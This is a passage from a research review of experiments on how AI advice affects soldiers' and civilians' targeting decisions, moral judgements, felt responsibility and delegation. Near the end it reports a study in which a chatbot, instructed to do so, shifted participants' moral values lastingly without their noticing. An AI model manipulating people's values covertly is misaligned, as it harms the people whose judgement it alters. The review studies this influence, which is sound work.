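Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues at UNSW Canberra had Australian cadets play a gunner guarding a patrol. They tested 54 cadets in August 2024 and another 27 that September. Each cadet watched 12 clips and either shot or held fire. In half the clips, a stranger in uniform or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each clip had a correct text label, an incorrect one or none.

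The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no effect on them. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for the labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the second group. The labels still had no detectable effect.

The researchers fitted a logistic model, which estimates how much each feature of a clip raises or lowers the log-odds of a correct decision. An estimate whose size is less than about twice its standard error (in brackets) could easily be due to chance.

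| Feature | Cabin, clear | Cabin, blurred | Passer-by, clear | Passer-by, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or phone instead of a weapon | −1.72 (0.18) | −1.67 (0.22) | −0.29 (0.25) | −1.06 (0.39) |
| Correct label | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.27 (0.40) |
| No label | 0.14 (0.21) | −0.55 (0.31) | −0.15 (0.34) | 0.29 (0.43) |

None of the eight label estimates passes that test. The object the stranger carried mattered far more. The model predicts that cadets would correctly shoot a uniformed man with a rifle 94 per cent of the time in clear footage, but correctly spare the same man with a camera only 32 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent in blurred footage. The cadets evidently mistook the unusually shaped camera for a weapon, and accurate labels did not noticeably help them.

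The cadets were too quick to shoot, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe them as hesitant to pull the trigger and report that in clear footage 96.1 per cent of decisions were correct where holding fire was right, against 68.9 per cent where shooting was right. Those percentages are compatible with the study's overall accuracy and the number of photographers shot only if they are shares of the holds and shots that the cadets actually made. On that reading, 31 per cent of the shots in clear footage and 37 per cent in blurred footage were at somebody holding a camera or a phone.

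The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of the labels. In clear footage, cadets decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with incorrect ones. If the 648 decisions were independent and split evenly among the three conditions, the margin of error on the difference between correct and incorrect labels is about 8 percentage points either way. In blurred footage, cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels (72.2 per cent) than with correct ones (69.4 per cent), and the margin is about 12 points. The study could therefore have missed a five-point effect, which would matter a great deal to an army that makes thousands of such decisions. The team's 2023 pilot study suggested that labels have some influence.

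The cadets also thought that the labels affected them. Asked after each blurred clip, 38 per cent said that a correct label had influenced them for the better, and 45 per cent said that an incorrect one had influenced them for the worse. With clear footage, about half said that correct labels had no effect. In written comments, many said that they stopped trusting the AI once they noticed a mistake, and watched body language and movement instead. Some found the 20-second clips slow and lacking in urgency. The cadets were very confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and more confident with blurred footage than with clear.

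Half of the labels that appeared were wrong, so ignoring them was the right policy, even though the cadets were so poor at identifying the photographers by sight.

### Why the results conflict

One study measured the AI's influence by how often people reversed their decisions, and the other by how often they decided correctly. The two can be compared by how accurate people were when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong. The figures for Holbrook and colleagues are estimates from their published averages.

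| Experiment | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook, 135 students | about 91% | about 34% |
| Holbrook, 423 online adults | about 85% | about 20% |
| UNSW, 54 cadets, clear | 78.6% | 75.9% |
| UNSW, 27 cadets, blurred | 69.4% | 72.2% |

A gap of 57 points in one laboratory and 3 in another is far too large to be sampling error.

Holbrook's students had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, while the cadets could watch a person for 20 seconds. Difficulty alone can't explain why the cadets ignored the AI and the students didn't. Cadets with blurred footage ignored it too, though they were right 69 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the students were before they heard from the robot. The students, unlike the cadets, knew that they were unsure. A cadet who doubted a label could also look again at the stranger's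 hands and catch an error by the AI, which the students couldn't do because the symbol had gone. Dobos and colleagues note that the cadets heard beforehand that labels might be wrong, and the robot told the students much the same, so warnings explain less of the difference.

The robot's conversation and human face explain very little of the gap. In Experiment 2, Holbrook and colleagues compared the talking humanoid with a talking machine and with a machine that gave its opinions in a text box. Participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications with the humanoid, 68.9 per cent with the talking machine and 65.1 per cent with the text-box machine. The text-box machine was not completely silent, as a label would be, because it had explained the task aloud at the start.

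The form of the question may matter more. Holbrook's participants gave an answer, heard an objection and then had to answer again, which invites second thoughts. The cadets answered once, with the label on screen from the beginning. The AI's answers also differed in completeness. The robot's "enemy" fully answered the question the student faced. A cadet could believe the label "rifle" and still have to judge from the stranger's movements whether the stranger was hostile. No experiment has yet varied these two features while keeping the task the same, so we don't know how much each contributes to the effect.

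### Training and experience with AI

The cadets were also trained, while most of Holbrook's participants were not. Researchers have run an experiment on identifying aircraft with both trained and untrained people, which helps to test how much training matters. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, designed it for 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail. They practised five times, with feedback, and then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

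Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so they gave way in at most about 46 per cent of the disagreements. That is less than in Holbrook's game but still substantial, and these participants had less time and could still see part of the picture.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with experience. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and practical use into one index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The curve is shallow, though, and few people were at its upper end. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions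 about AI correctly. The researchers could not assign experience, so other differences between people may explain the pattern. And because the advice was random, switching more often did not necessarily mean worse judgement.

Skill at the task had a similar effect. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people who got them all right.

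Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public in the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer, they estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for practice scores, AI experience and other differences. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them.

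This is the closest thing to a replication across the two kinds of people, and it suggests that training explains some of the conflict between the results. It doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the cadets also did much better in practice (77 per cent correct against 52), came from one country and took part three years later, when far more people had used AI tools. Even if training explained the whole difference, halving the error rate would not be enough to reconcile Holbrook's result with the Australian one.

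Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and infer that whatever protects cadets from overreliance does not protect them from underreliance. The figure looks inflated, because the number of trials behind it is roughly what one would expect if it included all the easier rounds with AI advice, even those where the participant already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. It is therefore unclear how often cadets rejected a useful correction.

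Serving personnel may be even more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

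This study has the largest military sample of the four, and its task is the closest to actual targeting. But some of what looks like aversion to AI may be good judgement. An operator who sees that more civilians would die should demand more certainty before striking, and so will turn down more recommendations from any source. Rejecting the AI's recommendation is a fault only if the operator would have accepted the same evidence from an equally accurate human.

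### Time pressure

Participants in the two conflicting studies were not rushed. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked, and some of the Australians were bored. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds after AI advice, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily hidden aircraft, so haste may not have been the cause.

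Experiments outside the military setting have tested the effect of time pressure on its own. Rice and Keller (2009) found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People in a hurry tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. Time pressure may therefore help people use a reliable aid, though the title of a follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, suggests that the benefit is limited.

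Rieger and Manzey (2022) found in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* that time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of two experiments. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a poor one. The aid gave its advice either before or after the participant's own assessment. Person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. An aid could reduce the negative effects of time pressure, but only when it gave its advice after the participant's assessment.

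Given that last finding, a gunner's screen that shows a label from the start, as in the Australian clips, may help a rushed operator less than one that shows it after the operator has made a first judgment. But Holbrook's participants also received advice after judging for themselves, and it badly misled them because it was worthless. Asking people to judge first may help them use a good aid, but may not protect them from a bad one.

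Showing how an aid reached its advice may also help people who have to decide quickly. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) examined this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using a task where participants managed uninhabited vehicles. Their premise is that time pressure can make people use an aid less accurately and feel a heavier workload, whereas more transparent automation can make their use of it more accurate. But a transparent display also takes time to read, so it may not help with a five-second decision even if it helps when people have more time.

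### Killing without consequences

The robot's opinions in Holbrook's game had nothing to do with the photographs, so its disagreement must itself have caused the reversals. Records of real strikes could not establish this, because a real system is wrong most often in the cases that people also find hard.

The size of the harm in such an experiment depends on how inaccurate the researchers made the AI. Holbrook's students lost accuracy because their robot's advice was random. Had they deferred to the same degree to a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time, their accuracy would have risen from 72 per cent to about 86, and they would have gained from any robot that was right more than about two-thirds of the time. The experiment shows how readily people defer when they can't check the advice, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many civilians would die with a system that an army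 had tested.

The experiments also don't show how certain a person would want to be before killing someone. Holbrook's participants said that they took the task seriously, and the online experiment excluded anyone who said otherwise, but Holbrook and colleagues concede that the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble military procedure. They had also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a student who is 51 per cent sure that a target is an enemy is justified in firing. A soldier who will have to live with a mistake, or explain it to a court martial, could well want more certainty than that, though fear for the patrol could also lead the soldier to accept less.

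The Australian clips had a correct answer, defined by the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and so did the photographs. A participant who knew the facts had little left to decide. The experiments are a fair test of factual advice, but they leave out the choice an operator faces when the target is certainly an enemy and a family is in the house behind him.

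## Experiments in which an AI recommends the ethical choice

Researchers study value judgements separately from identification by giving people the facts and then having an AI recommend an option. These choices usually have no agreed right answer, so researchers can seldom count how often people were wrong to follow the advice. They measure how much people's choices shift with the advice, how responsible people say they feel and, sometimes, what reasons they give.

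### Choices without an AI

Even without an AI, people's willingness to sacrifice one person for five depends heavily on who the one is. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) had 172 civilian students and 75 cadets of the US Air Force Academy fly a simulated remote aircraft. In the military version, the simulator launched a missile at five suspected terrorists, and the pilot then received a message that the five were friendly soldiers. The pilot had ten seconds to redirect the missile to a place where it would kill one person instead of the five. In a firefighting version, the missile carried water and five firefighters had appeared in its path. A third group only chose whether to photograph five people or one.

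Each pilot faced the dilemma three times. The one person who would die if the pilot redirected the missile was first a peer, then a commander and finally a member of the pilot's family. Most pilots redirected the missile when it would kill a peer, but significantly fewer did when it would kill a relative. The civilians were also more reluctant to kill a commander than a peer. The cadets showed no significant difference between commander and peer, although the researchers had expected respect for authority to make them more protective of the commander. With only 22 cadets in the military version and 26 in the firefighting one, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

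The mission mattered too, at least for the civilians, who were more willing to sacrifice a relative to save firefighters than to save soldiers. Christen and colleagues report this difference in both samples, but their separate comparisons for the cadets don't show it. The victims always came in the same order, so repetition might explain some of the decline. This is unlikely for the civilians, because those who only took photographs showed no decline. However, the cadets who took photographs did redirect less often after the first round.

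Pilots who redirected mostly justified it with principles such as the greater good, while those who refused mostly pointed to who the victim was. The same pilot could do both within one session. Pilots took longer to redirect as the victim became more important, which the researchers read as a sign of emotional conflict.

*What I don't know can hurt you* (2024) reports a more direct test of collateral damage. In 2016, 464 American adults read about a US pilot who could bomb a farmhouse, killing both a maker of chemical weapons and a bystander. The researchers varied what participants knew about the bystander, and participants found the strike more acceptable when the bystander was unidentified. A display that shows bystanders as anonymous dots may therefore make a strike easier to approve even before an AI recommends it.

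### An AI that recommends whether to attack

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), a study at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, used a task in which the harm from each option is easy to calculate. Thirty-one cadets saw a radar grid with 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and, in most rounds, one enemy. If a cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but, in the hard cases, might also kill 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies, with a probability of between 10 and 50 per cent depending on their distance.

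Attacking loses fewer allied lives on average than holding fire when the number of allies at risk multiplied by the probability of losing them is below five. With 20 allies at risk, the expected loss is four at a probability of 20 per cent, so attacking is better, and six at 30 per cent, so holding fire is better.

The cadets had three levels of assistance. The lowest only marked the danger zone around the enemy on the screen. The next added a coloured scale that rated the risk to allies, which is factual advice. The highest recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever had the lower expected losses. This is moral advice because it assumes that the expected number of allied deaths should determine the choice, but a cadet might reasonably think it worse to kill ten allies than to let an enemy kill them.

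| Assistance | Choices with the lowest expected losses, all cases | Felt responsibility (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger zone only | 94.1% | 84 |
| Risk scale | 92.6% | 72 |
| Recommendation | 95.8% | 59 |

The cadets attacked in 54 per cent of the hard cases, and the level of assistance had no significant effect on this rate. The attack rate is a poor measure of influence, because seven of the 15 combinations of numbers and probabilities favour attacking, seven favour holding fire and one is a tie. A cadet who followed every recommendation would therefore attack about half the time, as would a cadet who chose at random. A better measure is the share of choices that minimised expected losses. This share was significantly higher with the recommendation than with the risk scale, but not significantly higher than with the danger zone alone. The cadets could do the arithmetic themselves,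 so the recommendation gave them little extra help.

In a later experiment by the same team, reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators with no AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The cadets again decided whether to attack when enemies were present and collateral damage was possible. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. This is better evidence than the pilot study that moral advice can sway soldiers, because the advice did not simply repeat a calculation they had already done.

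### Agency and responsibility

Both experiments also measured sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome by one's own action. People who are asked about this directly may give the answer that makes them look good, so the researchers also used an indirect measure called intentional binding. It relies on the fact that people tend to perceive the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they acted voluntarily. In the pilot study, a tone followed each cadet's choice after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the cadet estimated the gap. A shorter estimate indicates a stronger sense of agency.

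In the 2025 experiment, this implicit sense of agency was stronger in morally difficult cases than in easy ones, and stated responsibility was lower with either AI than without one. Because the two changes had different causes, they don't show that operators with an AI feel more in control than they admit.

The timing result is also less secure, because the pilot study found the reverse. Cadets underestimated the gap by about 119 milliseconds in the hard cases and 146 in the easy ones, which implies a weaker sense of agency when the choice was hard. The level of assistance had no detectable effect on their estimates. Stated responsibility fell with assistance in both experiments, so that finding is more dependable, even though people may give answers that flatter themselves. It fell with both the conservative and the aggressive AI, so an adviser can make operators feel less responsible without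 urging an attack.

### Four seconds to decide

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested whether 36 Belgian cadets and officers relied more on an AI when they had less time to decide. In the hard cases, an attack would eliminate a group of enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding fire could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide. In some blocks of trials, an AI made a recommendation after they had read the details.

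Participants attacked in 60 per cent of the hard cases, 96 per cent of the cases that clearly justified an attack and 2 per cent of those that clearly did not. The paper reports no effect of the AI or of time pressure on these rates. But participants felt less responsible with the AI, averaging 69.1 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75.2 without it. They also felt less responsible when they had 4 seconds to decide (70.8) than when they had 15 (73.3), and this drop was clearest in the hard cases.

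Salatino and colleagues suggest that the lower responsibility under time pressure fits the idea that haste leads to overreliance. Their data on choices don't show overreliance, but they don't rule it out either. If an AI recommended attack and restraint equally often, people could follow every recommendation without changing the average attack rate. To detect overreliance, researchers have to look at what people do when the recommendation is bad.

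*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, reports such a test on a very similar task with military cadets and officers, in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to choose the wrong and morally questionable option when the AI recommended it, which is evidence of overreliance, but time pressure did not increase this effect. They felt less responsible when they had the AI's help, especially under high time pressure, though they seemed to adjust how responsible they felt when the AI made a mistake.

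These results are mild evidence against Greene's model, which predicts fewer outcome-based choices under time pressure. They fit better with the view that people weigh lives quickly and unconsciously. However, the four-second limit may not have constrained people much. In the pilot study, cadets who could take 15 seconds averaged 4.6 seconds on a hard case, though their task was simpler.

The six-point fall in felt responsibility is small on a 200-point scale, and participants with the AI still rated themselves well towards the responsible end. The pilot study found a 25-point fall. It asked about responsibility once at the end of each block, whereas the later study asked after every decision, when the participant had just seen the result. People may find it easier to disown a block of decisions than a single decision whose result they have just seen, but nobody has tested that explanation.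 Neither study meets both conditions for moral buffering, because neither found that operators who felt less responsible also attacked more.

### A familiar adviser that reverses its advice

Most of these participants had only just started using the AI, but Tossell and colleagues had 62 US cadets work with an adviser for three months as part of a military course. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human. Both advisers gave the same help with intelligence, target validation and threat analysis. The cadets then faced a simplified, five-option version of the war dilemma that Guzmán and colleagues had used to study graded trade-offs.

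| Option | Who dies | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | a balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | all the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

Each cadet first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended in writing that the cadet minimise total deaths, which meant choosing option 5, and the cadet chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant choosing option 1, and the cadet chose a third time.

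After the first recommendation, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer. The median choice moved from option 2 to option 3, so the advice did not lead most cadets to choose killing every civilian. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 (93 per cent) changed again, and the median returned to 2. Everyone who changed at this stage moved towards protecting civilians.

The robot and the human had almost the same influence, with 49 per cent of cadets changing their first answer for the robot and 48 per cent for the human. The groups were small, so the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points either way.

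Tossell and colleagues report that 16 of the 30 cadets ended exactly where they had started, and treat the other 14 as having made a lasting change. But only one cadet in the whole sample finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 must have finished more protective of civilians. These cadets had moved past their starting point in the direction of the latest advice, and the researchers measured this immediately after giving that advice.

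### The reasons the cadets gave

The cadets' 101 written explanations are the main direct evidence of how operators reason about moral advice. Two raters sorted the explanations into four themes, and one explanation could fit several themes. The shares below combine cadets who had human advisers with those who had robot advisers.

| Theme | After advice to minimise total deaths | After advice to minimise civilian deaths |
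|---|---|---|
| Saving the most lives or completing the mission | 47% | 27% |
| A duty to protect civilians | 32% | 56% |
| Trust or distrust of the adviser | 18% | 10% |
| The soldier's duty to bear the risk | 15% | 29% |

Many cadets who resisted the first recommendation wrote that soldiers had signed up for the fight and civilians had not. Respondents in the survey by Guzmán and colleagues likewise gave civilians more weight when the soldiers were volunteers. Other cadets compromised, including one who took the next best option because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Cadets advised by the robot often doubted its standing to give such advice, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". Those advised by the human disagreed with the advice or criticized the man ("He's an idiot") but didn't question whether he could reason morally.

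No more than 8 per cent of explanations at either stage amounted to saying that the cadet was just following the adviser. Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice changed how cadets weighed the considerations. That is plausible, but the cadets wrote their explanations after choosing, and people often find respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds. Some may also have misread the options. One cadet claimed to have switched to an answer that minimised total deaths while placing the burden on the soldiers, but no option did both.

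The design leaves open why the cadets moved back toward protecting civilians. The advice to do so always came second, and it matched most cadets' initial leaning. Tossell and colleagues call the shift a "moral rebound", meaning that people reassert their own values after going along with a machine. The cadets could equally have been following whatever advice came last. Giving half of them the recommendations in the opposite order would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

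The study also had no group that chose three times without advice. Some people change an answer simply because someone asks them again, which they take as a sign that something was wrong with the first answer. Others try to do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. An adviser that reverses itself without new facts makes the purpose of the exercise fairly obvious, and one cadet described adjusting the answer to follow the adviser's "request of minimizing death". Every cadet had also known their adviser for three months, so the study can't show whether familiarity made the advice more persuasive.

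### Advice to members of the public

Experiments with civilians are much larger and avoid some of these problems. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) reports three online experiments run in March 2021 with a final sample of 1,593 US residents. Participants imagined that they had to favour either a friend or a stranger, for example when giving out the next place on a kidney waiting list. An adviser told them either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was not.

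In the first experiment, with 633 people, an algorithm's advice that it was acceptable moved participants 13 points towards the friend on a 100-point scale. The same advice from a human moved them 16 points, a difference well within chance. In the third experiment, participants disregarded a human adviser who was a convicted criminal, but an algorithm that supposedly imitated convicted criminals still influenced them.

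Two weeks after its release in 2022, ChatGPT's answers sometimes favoured sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes opposed it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 US residents, who then judged either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. In the footbridge version, 63 per cent of those who saw an answer favouring the sacrifice approved of pushing the man, compared with 25 per cent of those who saw an answer opposing it.

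Eighty per cent of participants said that they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made depended on which advice they happened to read, so many participants had underestimated its influence. They were more likely to see this influence on others, since only 67 per cent thought that other people would have judged the same way without advice.

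The size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis covers only the 767 people (41 per cent) who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The researchers registered this rule in advance, which was sensible because people who didn't take in the advice can't show much about its influence. But people who ignored the advice were probably more likely to forget it, and excluding them would make the advice look more persuasive than it was.

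The same team's follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that it hardly mattered whether ChatGPT gave reasons for its advice. When it recommended pushing the man, 70 per cent of participants approved if it gave a reason and 77 per cent if it gave none. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment in which the advice contradicted generally accepted moral norms. The experiment adapted Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people hear a group give plainly wrong answers. Among 165 participants, an AI that explained its answers had about as much influence as a human majority.

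### Whether an AI persuades as much as a human

Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, compared AI and human advice in four studies and found no meaningful difference in any. In the first, 1,168 people answered nine dilemmas with duty-based advice, outcome-based advice or no advice. Any advice was presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Duty-based advice reliably led to more duty-based choices, while outcome-based advice had little effect. Advice also made the hardest dilemmas feel easier and made people feel less responsible in the less severe ones.

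The second study used twenty everyday dilemmas, and both selfish and altruistic advice swayed participants. In the third, participants heard from an AI and a human at once. When the two agreed, participants mostly followed them. When they disagreed, the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed mattered more than its source. In the fourth, participants decided, received advice and decided again. They were much less likely to keep their first choice when the advice opposed it, especially if that choice had been to sacrifice someone for the greater good.

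Outcome-based advice had a weak effect in Wolff's first study, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Half of Tossell's cadets changed their answers after such advice, perhaps because a five-point scale let them make a small concession. The scale can't explain why 63 per cent of Krügel's participants approved of pushing a man off a bridge, which most people normally reject. The exclusions in Krügel's study may account for part of the difference. Wolff's result is also ambiguous, because duty-based advice in a classic dilemma is usually also advice to do nothing. People may have welcomed permission not to act rather than a reminder of the rule against killing.

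AI and human advice seem about equally persuasive across these experiments, but the comparison is narrow because Tossell, Krügel and Wolff varied the supposed source of the advice and kept its content the same. A real AI might give different advice from a human or from another AI model. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the trolley dilemmas to two OpenAI models from 2024, asking each question 1,000 times. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5 per cent of the time and never recommended pushing the man. o1-mini, a model built to reason before answering, recommended pulling the lever 99.2 per cent of the time and pushing the man 40.1 per cent of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results show that a software update can change the moral advice operators receive even if nobody intended it to.

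### Changed values, excuses or second answers

A second chance to answer can't explain most of these shifts. Krügel's participants judged the dilemma only once, after reading the advice, and their judgements depended on it. In Wolff's fourth study everyone answered twice, and people changed their minds much more when the advice contradicted their first answer. Tossell's study of cadets is the exception. It had no comparison group without advice, so we can't tell how many of the 30 would have changed their answers anyway.

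The evidence that people use advice as an excuse is mixed. If they do, they should be influenced most by advice that permits what they would otherwise feel guilty about, but in Wolff's first study, advice against sacrificing someone had more influence than advice in favour. Participants in the Belgian experiments did feel less responsible, but this also happened when the AI was cautious. The clearest support comes from choices about money. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* reports that people who involved an AI in dividing a sum gave the other person significantly less. The trolley and drone experiments may be bad at detecting excuses because people feel little guilt about an imaginary killing.

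*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that advice can change what people value. Fifty-three participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four others with a neutral one. The persuasive conversations made people stricter or more lenient, as intended, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, a large effect. Two weeks later, the shift had grown to 1.0 to 2.1 standard deviations. The neutral conversations produced no change, which again suggests that the shift did not come from simply answering a second time. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

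Even so, the participants' views on punishment, a closely related question, did not change. The sample was small, and a conversation gives a chatbot far more room to persuade than a one-line recommendation on an operator's screen. Tossell's cadets, who received only short recommendations, changed direction as soon as their adviser did. Short recommendations most likely work by drawing attention to one of several considerations the person already accepts, such as the number of deaths or the innocence of civilians. An operator could then follow the advice sincerely, give a good reason for doing so and choose differently the next time the AI stressed something else.

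## Experiments on felt responsibility and delegation

The Belgian cadets felt a little less responsible when an AI recommended an option, but they still made every decision themselves. Designers can restrict operators' choices by disabling options that seem unsafe, and some systems let operators delegate the decision entirely. Experiments have tested how restriction and delegation affect operators, and how much outsiders blame operators when something goes wrong.

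### When the AI removes options

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people recruited online oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Each flight had a problem, such as bad weather, and the screen listed six possible actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. For the first nine flights, the AI always left the right action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were for it.

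People who could select only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while people with two options felt as responsible as people with six. People with one option also crashed less often on the first nine flights, but cutting the list from six to four or two brought no detectable improvement. The AI removed the worst options first, and participants could probably have ruled those out themselves.

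The only restriction that made the drone safer was therefore the one that made people feel less responsible for it. This is a dilemma for anyone who puts a person in charge of a machine both to prevent accidents and to answer for them, as laws on human oversight often intend. But the safety gain came entirely from the AI. Its single option was always right, so participants could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time, and the drone would have done at least as well without them. If the AI had offered the wrong action on one flight in five, none of them could have got more than 80 per cent right.

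Participants almost never rejected all the actions. Faas and colleagues count 44 rejections in 2,800 decisions, although their figures for the four groups add up to 50. Rejecting could not save the drone, so they call it a pseudo-choice and argue that oversight built on such choices is neither effective nor morally responsible. They advise designers that removing bad options does not harm felt responsibility as long as a meaningful choice remains.

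On the flight that participants rated, all six actions led to a crash, so nobody had a meaningful choice. People with two or more buttons felt responsible anyway, presumably because they thought another button might have worked. Felt responsibility seems to depend on whether people appear to have a choice, and an institution could create that appearance by adding a second, useless button. The operator would then feel responsible for an accident they could not have prevented, and would serve the institution as a moral crumple zone.

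### Who hands the choice over

When asked, most people oppose letting machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, suspected that people feel differently when the decision is their own. In two experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they offered 5,639 participants a choice between two real donations. By default, $5 would buy one child a mosquito net. Participants could instead send $7 to a charity that would give seven children vitamin A. Both donations reduce the risk that a young child dies, and participants gained nothing from either. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

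Before choosing a donation, participants could delegate the decision. If they did, they would never learn which donation was made. Half of the participants could delegate to an AI, and the other half to another participant.

| Group | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 800 people, mostly students | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second experiment, German and US samples | 27.8% | 18.3% |
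| – when the donation was real | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| – when it was hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most people made the decision themselves, but they were more willing to delegate it to an AI than to a person. Making the donation real increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to people. The reduction surprised the researchers, who suggest that people think "if a human decides, it should be me". People who found the choice hard also delegated more often. In the second experiment, 41 per cent of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 17 per cent of those who called it very easy.

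Hüholt and Szech think people use the AI to escape responsibility, but the reasons participants gave in the first experiment only partly support this. Of those who delegated to a person, 44 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19 per cent of those who delegated to the AI. Because more people chose the AI, these shares come to 12 and 13 people, out of about 400 in each group. Most of the extra demand for the AI came from people who said it would make a better decision. Thirty people gave this reason for choosing the AI, and one gave it for choosing a person.

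Hüholt and Szech argue that this belief is an excuse. In the second experiment, people who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. An honest opinion of AI shouldn't depend on whether the money is real, so the researchers infer that people talk themselves into trusting a machine when they need a reason to use it. The shift is small, and even the higher rating is below the middle of the scale. But participants knew nothing about this AI, so they had no grounds for expecting it to choose better than a person. It was a neural network trained on the choices of people who had decided for themselves.

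People who delegated rated their responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and a further quarter-point lower if they had delegated to the AI. People who already feel less responsible may be more likely to delegate, so this doesn't show that delegating made them feel less responsible.

### Delegation and dishonesty

The Karlsruhe participants could not profit from handing over the decision. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Stephan Tontrup and Christopher Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a recipient who had no say. The allocators could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. This made the session much longer, but about 35 per cent chose it, and they gave less than those who did not.

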